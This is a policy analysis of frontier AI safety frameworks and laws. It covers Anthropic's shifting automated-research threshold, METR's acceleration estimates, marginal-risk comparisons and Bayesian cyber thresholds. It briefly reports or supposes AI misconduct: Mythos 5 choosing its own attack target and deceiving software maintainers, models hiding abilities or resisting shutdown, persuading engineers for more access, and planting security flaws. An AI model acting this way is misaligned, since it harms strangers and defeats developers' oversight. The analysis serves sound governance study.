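Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, shows how hard it can be to write a capability threshold. One of its thresholds concerns AI that does AI research. If models greatly speed up AI development, other dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards.

Anthropic added a threshold of this kind in 2024 and has rewritten it several times. Williams and Freund compare the earlier wording with the February 2026 wording in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's records cover the later changes.

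| Date | Version | What would cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2.1 | First line: a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Second line: it can dramatically accelerate the growth of AI's abilities |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | A model can fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | AI's overall abilities improve twice as fast. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
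| July 2026 | 3.4 | Overall progress speeds up. AI help that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere is not enough |

The April change was larger than it looks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so the gain becomes 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal improvement in one.

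Tripling researchers' productivity wouldn't triple their results, because they also need computing power for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR uses a simple model in which labour and experiments count equally. Results grow with the square root of labour, so tripling them takes nine times the labour. In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity would make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast and AI's overall progress only about 20% faster. A reader who took the February wording to mean productivity would therefore have expected the threshold to be reached much earlier.

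Version 3.4 gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to still faster progress.

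Including a test of speed was sensible. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and objected that the report's argument did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

### The November 2026 determination

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates how much progress had sped up. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other developers' models.

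The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its speed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. New techniques can also speed up progress, even if humans do all the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

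Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, reads it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR's figures leave some room for doubt. The policy's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and also twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Suppose the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so the current pace is only about 1.7 times what it would have been. The 80% figure is too uncertain to settle the matter, but the example shows that progress can meet the first condition without meeting the second.

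Anthropic's own estimates were also very close to the threshold. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that private version. With estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, but a threshold of exactly 2 treats them differently.

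METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the capability threshold. A model can cross such a threshold while its risk stays low, because the threshold is meant to give early warning.

Anthropic reached its decision on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts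 expected acceleration.

Counting expectations makes sense for an early warning, because benchmarks can show faster progress only after researchers have finished the work behind it. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had noticed a past acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check forecasts they haven't seen, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Zinner adds that the filing didn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

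### Do the lines move as models approach them?

The timing of Anthropic's changes raises the suspicion that it moves a line when a model gets close to it. In a November 2025 thread that wunan reposted on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk pointed out that, by Anthropic's account, models were close to the maximum score on all of its tests of AI research ability. Wijk saw little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon, though he suspected that staff had overestimated how much AI was helping them.

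On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher line, but that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed it. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed that line. Anthropic had promised that once a model crossed the line, the company would publish an argument that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund note that the new policy only recommends such an argument to the industry as a whole.

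Anthropic replies that the policy is a "living document" and that it records every change. It presented the April revision as a clarification, although in the version 3.4 changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes" that brought the wording closer to its original intent. It defends the July revision by arguing that the threshold should detect self-reinforcing AI progress. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at a steady pace.

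These explanations are reasonable, and an entry-level researcher's job was awkward to test for. But the April and July revisions each ruled out an interpretation under which a model would have reached the threshold sooner. A developer could address much of the suspicion by judging its next model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results.

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also defended the rewrite by arguing that a company has an incentive to deny crossing a line when crossing it could force the company into very expensive safeguards or a pause. The November determination fits this argument, because Anthropic declared the line crossed under a policy that did not require it to stop. Without that requirement, the threshold is more believable as a warning, but it restrains the company less. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to search the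 records for trouble, and pursue ambitious security research.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A developer can assess a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline, rather than by absolute risk, which is the total risk present. Suppose a country would suffer 10 major cyberattacks a year without AI, existing models raise that to 30, and a new model would raise it to 33. The new model adds three attacks a year compared with a world that has today's models, but AI as a whole would add 23 compared with a world without AI. A developer that reports only the three attacks is accurate but leaves out the 20 that existing models already add.

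Meta's framework includes a comparison of this kind. It starts from outcomes that Meta wants to prevent, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected company network, and describes how an attacker might cause each one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, testers then ask whether the model could "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. Starting from outcomes is better than only listing abilities, because the developer must then explain how an ability would lead to harm.

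However, the word "uniquely" can let the least careful company set the standard for the others. Suppose two companies each have a model that could break into such a network. While neither model has been released, both should fail, because each would be the only one available to attackers if released. If one company releases its model anyway, the other can argue that its own no longer enables anything unique.

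A serious argument for marginal comparisons is that if attackers can already download a model that gives them the same help, holding back a new one hurts its honest users and barely hinders the attackers. The argument is strongest when the existing model is just as good, just as easy to use and impossible to recall. It is weaker when the existing model is protected by another company's filters, because that company could still improve them.

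### How small increases add up

A rule that compares each model only with the one before it can let risk grow without limit. Suppose a developer may release a model if it carries at most 10% more risk than its predecessor. If every release adds the full 10%, the risk after *n* releases is 1.1ⁿ times the original, which is about double after seven releases and 2.6 times after ten, even though every model passed. The same can happen across an industry. If two companies take turns releasing models and each compares its model with the other's latest, the risk reaches 2.6 times the original after five releases each.

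Developers might not even notice the increases. Suppose safeguards fail in 5% of attempts on one model and 5.5% on the next, a relative increase of 10%. Testers would need about 31,000 attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A smaller test would often find no significant change, and the developer would approve the release.

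The remedy is a fixed baseline. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, for instance, depends on whether a model could replace experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, and Anthropic suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Comparing each release with that world would show the whole increase since 2023. A fixed baseline becomes harder to imagine as the years pass, but a developer can keep an old model and run the same tests on it and the new one.

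### When one company holds back and others don't

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy was based on absolute risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment.

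Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If it stopped while others continued, companies with weaker protections would determine how fast AI advances, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It admits that this situation hasn't arisen yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument depends on what happens to the work a cautious company gives up. Suppose three companies have equal numbers of customers. The careful one adds one unit of risk a year and the other two add three each, for a total of seven. If the careful company closes and its customers give up AI, the total falls to six. But if its customers split evenly between the other two, and the risk from each grows in proportion, the total rises to nine. Such an increase is plausible for misuse, because attackers would move to the less guarded models. It is less convincing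 for a misaligned model inside the careful company, because stopping work on that model removes its danger, although rivals may grow faster with the extra revenue.

All three companies could use the same argument to keep going, even though all of them would be safer if they stopped together. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and makes some commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has an AI model that can automate research, and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic promises to match their overall safety. The November determination brings the first condition for a delay closer to being met, but because rivals are near the frontier, Anthropic may never have clear evidence of a lead.

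Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They worry most that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown the world that the company thought the danger was real, but a published report admitting high risk won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

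However, Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. Earlier versions of its policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version widened it to cases where a rival was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund argue that retaining the promise to pause and then using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company won't keep, and note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish more about its risks.

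Their preference for honesty is right, but honesty doesn't make the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic's policy partly recognises this. The company says it will admit when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the amount it adds is small. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These steps tell the public about the danger but don't limit it. Williams and Freund also argued that a company with Anthropic's view of the problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's June proposal to governments and Amodei's November plan have since partly done that.

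### Building a threshold from probabilities

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including some who wrote the earlier recommendations on intolerable risk, want to return to estimating risk itself. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise developers' cyber thresholds for vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant", for unclear baselines, and for treating a model as risky just above a line and safe just below it. They also argue that comparing new models with earlier AI, rather than with what people can do without AI, can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

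A few thresholds are more exact. The AI company Magic sets its threshold at a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker must spend to find unknown software flaws or break into critical infrastructure. Meta refers to flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. OpenAI once proposed a doubling of productivity on important hacking tasks but later removed it, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

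They propose building thresholds with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, called nodes, with arrows showing which facts affect which others. Each node has a set of possible states, each with a probability. When new evidence about one node arrives, the network recalculates the probabilities of the other nodes.

For example, suppose an attack depends on whether an AI model writes expert-quality attack code and whether defenders repair their software quickly. Researchers might estimate these chances of success:

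| | Fast repairs | Slow repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-quality code | 10% | 40% |
| Weaker code | 1% | 5% |

If there is a 30% chance that the code is expert quality and a 60% chance that repairs are fast, the attack has about an 8.4% chance of success:

0.3 × (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.40) + 0.7 × (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 0.084

That is below a threshold of 10%. If new tests then raise the chance of expert-quality code to 90%, the chance of success rises to about 20%, which exceeds the threshold. Raising the chance of fast repairs from 60% to 90% would lower the chance of success to about 12%, which is still too high. The network therefore gives the developer a reason to restrict the model as well as help the defenders, which a capability score alone could not do.

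Researchers can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. Under the original assumptions, if an attack succeeds, the probability that the code was expert quality rises from 30% to about 78%. They could use real incidents this way to correct their view of what attackers get from AI.

Filling in the numbers takes a lot of evidence. Jackson and colleagues list benchmark results, tests by hired attackers, records of real incidents, reports on criminals' methods and expert opinion. They suggest treating an expert's opinion as a chosen number of imaginary observations, so that it affects the estimate less as real data accumulate. If an expert puts the success rate at 10% and researchers give that opinion the weight of 20 cases, it counts as two successes in 20. If 30 of the next 100 real attacks succeed, the combined estimate is 32 out of 120, or about 27%.

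Engineers and scientists use Bayesian networks for rare accidents, including ship collisions and chain reactions in chemical plants. Cybersecurity is a good place to try them with AI because companies have collected data on attacks for years. But Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on attacks involving AI, that experts disagree about the dangers, and that companies may exaggerate threats in industry reports to sell protection against them. There is even less data on dangers such as loss of control, so most of the numbers for them would be opinions. The calculation also can't determine what counts as intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society.

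Researchers would have to keep revising the diagram as well as the numbers. A network in which every attack begins with a human criminal would not have covered the events of July 2026, when Mythos 5 chose its own target.

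## Which risks do developers' frameworks and laws count, and which do they leave out?

A developer can set a threshold only for a harm it has decided to count. Leading developers and the governments that regulate them count different harms, and two of the developers are inconsistent between their own documents.

Developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they identify and limit the gravest risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit in 2024. Nine of them cover two to four kinds of risk. The usual ones are cyberattacks, CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), manipulation and loss of control.

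Anthropic and OpenAI now have two frameworks each. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out the companies' own priorities. The companies wrote the other two, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, with legal duties in mind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework. Developers can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

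The table shows which documents have a category for each kind of harm. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored.

| Document | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Manipulation | Social harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
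| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, proposal for legislation (June 2026) | Biological only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
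| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act as amended | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes | Partly |

Some risks are only partly covered. OpenAI puts several abilities related to loss of control in "research categories", which it studies but doesn't yet treat as grounds for extra safeguards. They include whether a model can hide its abilities or prevent its own shutdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The EU Code names four risks that every signatory must assess and asks signatories to consider others, such as risks to public mental health, non-discrimination and economic security.

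Anthropic's policy has no category for lost jobs or discrimination, but its threshold for automated research partly concerns concentrated power. The company worries that very fast research could upset the balance of power within and between countries. It recommends that any developer at this threshold have controls that even its chief executive can't bypass.

### How developers choose

Anthropic explains its choice in an appendix to its February 2026 Risk Report. It thinks that studying a few risks closely leads to better safeguards than spreading its staff across many. Its criteria are:

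- The possible damage is large and reasonably likely. Anthropic sometimes makes a rough estimate of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally.
- AI clearly adds to the danger posed by other technologies and existing conditions.
- The scenario is believable in the light of history. Attacks that have been rare or have done little damage get lower priority, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that.
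- Other factors favour working on it, for example because the work would also help against other threats, or because warning signs might come too late for anyone to respond.

The criterion about history excludes far-fetched scenarios, but Anthropic has to rely on the criterion's exception to include biological weapons. Biological attacks have been rare, and the best-known recent case, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people in the United States. These weapons belong on the list only if AI will give many more people expert help, as Anthropic fears it will.

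One argument against including mass unemployment is that economists can watch employment fall month by month, while a new pandemic might spread before anyone knew about it. That is a good reason for a company to work on the pandemic first, but a weaker reason to set no limit on job losses, because the people who see the warning may not act on it.

Anthropic studies many of the harms it leaves out. Its researchers track how AI affects jobs, and others work on child safety, political bias, self-harm and chatbots that encourage users' delusions. But Anthropic concluded that its models pass a "societal cost-benefit test" after judging the risk from each of its priority threats to be low, so the test provides little evidence about whether the benefits also outweigh these other harms.

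According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Meta instead ask whether a risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The "net new" test resembles the question in Meta's framework of whether a model could "uniquely enable" an attack. Job losses would probably not qualify as instantaneous or irremediable, because they build up slowly and governments can repair some of the damage.

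Requiring a risk to be measurable is harder to defend. A company can't set a useful threshold for a risk it can't measure, but being hard to measure doesn't make a harm smaller. Stelling and colleagues also complain that OpenAI and Meta don't explain which test each excluded risk failed.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, leaves nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and models that copy themselves out of its framework. It argues that studies of these dangers use immature methods and often lack a clear threat model. That is a fair description of much of the research, but Cohere is treating ignorance about a risk as a reason to exclude it. If every developer reasoned this way, nobody would have much incentive to do better studies.

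### Manipulation

OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). OpenAI said it would address persuasion through other means, including its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

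Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches a "high" or "critical" level in a tracked category needs stronger safeguards. Once persuasion was dropped from the framework, even a large jump in a model's ability to change people's minds would no longer trigger those safeguards.

One argument for the change is that a propaganda campaign usually runs for weeks, so investigators have a chance to find it and close the accounts behind it. Another is that it's hard to show that a model changed an election result when voters hear from thousands of other sources. But a country can't easily repeat an election, and a model that is good at persuasion could also persuade an engineer to give it more access, which could lead to loss of control. Rules about political campaigns don't address that second danger.

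In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the EU. In it, OpenAI again counts harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU Code requires signatories to assess. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, leaves manipulation out. The law seems to explain this difference better than any new evidence about persuasion does.

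The EU Code defines "harmful manipulation" more narrowly than most people would. It covers attempts to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so a chatbot that persuades one person to hand over their savings would not normally qualify.

### Cyberattack

Anthropic has a similar split over cyberattacks, which it monitors but sets no threshold for. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. Its February Risk Report mentions cyberattacks as a subject for the team that monitors misuse, but neither that report nor the August one includes them among its main threats.

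In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a law that would make developers assess four risks, including offensive cyber operations. It chose risks whose harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and which advanced AI could plausibly enable soon. Anthropic revised its own policy in July but did not add cyberattacks. In November, Amodei gave cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples of misuse whose risk depends on a developer's safeguards.

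The documents differ partly because they have different purposes. Anthropic's general-release models normally block hacking requests, and its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks. The sabotage threat in its Risk Reports also includes a model that hides security flaws in important software, but not an ordinary criminal who uses the model to break into a hospital's computers.

A company can reasonably ask for a law that demands more than it does alone, because its competitors would have to bear the same costs. This argument is stronger for an expensive safeguard than for a chapter in a report. The omission also became harder to defend in August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models. If Anthropic judges its own residual risk from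 cyberattacks to be low, its Risk Reports should explain why, as they do for biological weapons.

### What the laws call a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, how it happens and what the model does. It must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

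- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and what it does is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that anyone could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

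The exclusion for public information covers only what is available from libraries, websites and other sources that are not AI models. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to an earlier model or a rival's chatbot that gives the same dangerous advice.

SB 53 specifies how severe a catastrophic risk must be but not what probability is acceptable, so it doesn't provide a complete risk threshold. Within limits, the developer decides that probability. It must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and Stelling and colleagues report that it can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

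New York's legislature originally set the threshold for human harm in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries. As amended, the act closely follows California's definition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Audits should make developers' reports more trustworthy, but they don't by themselves widen the range of harms the law covers.

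The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models, can spread widely, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must result from the models' reach or from their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and can cover far more than SB 53 does, but a developer and a regulator can disagree about what counts as significant.

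Developers draw their own lines in still other places:

| Source | What counts as catastrophic, severe or systemic |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, with no number |
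| AI Act | A significant impact on the EU market or society, with no number |

OpenAI's governance framework sets a threshold close to California's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. An attack that kills 500 people is therefore well above the threshold in one OpenAI document and below it in the other. Anthropic acknowledges such a difference. Its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain meaning of the words, and the company addresses statutory definitions in separate documents.

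### Anthropic's proposal for a law

Anthropic's June proposal shows how scope can determine what a government may do. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to assess biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of those three worse. The list omits chemical weapons, which Anthropic's own policy includes.

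Covered developers would publish a safety framework and, at least every six months, a report on the risk that remains in each category. An independent evaluator would then publish a review. Anthropic offers lawmakers several options for enforcement. In one, if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four categories, a government agency could fine the developer, block its next release or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

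A severe risk outside those categories would not give the agency that power. Anthropic expects the list to need changing as AI develops. It also wants Congress to leave states free to regulate other harms. On catastrophic risk, it wants Congress to override state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as the proposal. Leaving states free to regulate other harms is an important protection, because a narrow federal law that replaced all state laws would leave many harms unregulated.

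The proposal also requires developers to report certain incidents within 15 days, including theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. Under this wording, Anthropic probably would not have had to report the July 2026 attack by Mythos 5, because the model deceived outside software maintainers rather than Anthropic, nobody was hurt, and no weights were stolen. A law meant to give early warning should cover a model that attacks strangers without permission, even if the attack fails.

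### Three invented cases

Three cases show how the conditions in SB 53 work together. In the first, an attacker releases a nerve agent with a chatbot's help and kills 60 people. In the second, a chatbot gives people bad medical advice or encourages them to harm themselves, and 1,000 of them die in separate events over a year. In the third, companies replace two million workers with AI, and each worker loses $40,000 a year.

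| Case | Is the harm large enough? | Is it a single incident? | Does the model do something on the list? | Does SB 53 count it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it gave expert-level help with the weapon | Yes |
| 1,000 separate deaths | Only when added together | No | Probably not | No |
| Two million lost jobs | No deaths or property damage | No | No | No |

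Small changes to the first case can affect whether the 60 deaths count. If the attacker had used an ordinary bomb instead of a CBRN weapon, the deaths would not count unless the model had acted on its own or escaped control. They would also not count if the chatbot had only repeated instructions that anyone could find in a library.

SB 53 counts a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and kills 60 patients if the model runs the attack alone. If a criminal closely directs the model at every step, an attack with the same death toll doesn't meet the law's condition that the model act without meaningful human oversight. This is a strange result, since criminals who use AI as a tool are a large part of the danger that developers' cyber thresholds address.

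More than 16 times as many people die in the second case as in the first. A lawyer might argue that releasing one faulty version of the chatbot was the single incident, but bad advice is still not a cyberattack or a CBRN weapon, and the model did not evade anyone's control.

Scattered deaths are no less serious, but they call for a different kind of threshold because it is hard to tell which ones a chatbot helped cause. If a billion people use chatbots and about 9 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year, about 90,000 users would die that way each year even if chatbots had no effect. A regulator would therefore learn very little from counting deaths that followed a conversation. Researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use the product, or study what happened when the developer changed it. California has a separate law for companion chatbots, which requires their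 operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

The third case costs workers $80 billion a year, 80 times the $1 billion threshold in SB 53. SB 53 still wouldn't count it, because lost wages are not damage to property and these losses result from decisions by thousands of employers, not a single incident. None of the developers' frameworks in the table would count it either. A signatory to the EU Code might have to consider it as a risk to economic security, but job loss is not among the four risks that all signatories must assess.

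### Europe's separate rules for other harms

The EU deals with many everyday harms by regulating particular uses of AI. For example, it bans "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

A ban suits this harm better than a risk threshold does. Nobody has to estimate a probability or wait until 50 people have been harmed, because lawmakers have decided that the use itself is unacceptable. A ban also covers a small app that runs on a weak model, which a rule for the most capable models would not.

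Uses such as hiring, lending and education are harder cases, because they can be valuable when the software works well. The AI Act classes many of them as high-risk and requires precautions such as risk management and human oversight. But the EU has postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

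Hiring software that rejects the same good applicants at ten companies could therefore be in use for another year before these duties apply to it. Laws on discrimination and personal data still give the applicants some protection. But a developer's statement that it follows the EU's rules for advanced models does not cover whether its hiring software is fair, though readers could easily assume it does.

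Separate rules also work only for harms that somebody has thought to regulate. No single use of AI causes mass unemployment, so lawmakers can't address it by banning one kind of app.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who were at SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They took most of their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises its decisions. These are some of the results:

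| Framework | Overall score | Score for identifying risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point. It would score three times the median but still get barely half the available marks. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use.

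The study found particular weaknesses in how developers choose which risks to cover. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they left risks out. No company scored above 10% on searching for kinds of risk that nobody had identified. Amazon and G42 suggest that their testers might come across new risks, but neither describes a process for finding them. A developer that tests only for the risks on its list may not discover a new one until it causes an accident.

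A framework that covers more risks isn't necessarily better. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four of the study's risk areas: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and automated AI research. Its overall score was slightly below Meta's because its framework used more discretionary language and Meta's described threat scenarios and monitoring in more detail. Other rankings, which are also based on published research and test results, put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

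The scores measure written promises, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a company that breaks its promises could score well. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. They also took their criteria from a proposal they call aspirational, so a low score means that a framework falls short of practice in older industries, not that the company's models are dangerous.

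SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third, so that ranking calls for extra caution. Anthropic's score could now be higher or lower, because the study graded version 2.2 of its policy, from before the company dropped its promise to pause and added regular Risk Reports. The study also gave OpenAI credit for tracking several abilities related to loss of control, although OpenAI had only made them research categories. OpenAI's score of 63% for covering known risks, the highest of the twelve, may therefore be slightly inflated.

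### An outside evaluator's choice

Six companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework had not done so by the time of the study. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had not made the promise or published a framework. DeepSeek later commissioned an assessment from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, which designed the tests and interpreted the results. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them.

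Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. This list is close to the EU Code's, but it omits nuclear and radiological weapons. The loss-of-control tests included the model's ability to improve itself. Concordia AI did not assess job losses or discrimination.

The model was less capable than the leading models in all five areas. Concordia AI's main concerns about misuse were cyberattacks and biological tasks. The model could help a person find and exploit security flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. An evaluator that used only the thresholds in Anthropic's policy would have missed one of these two concerns.

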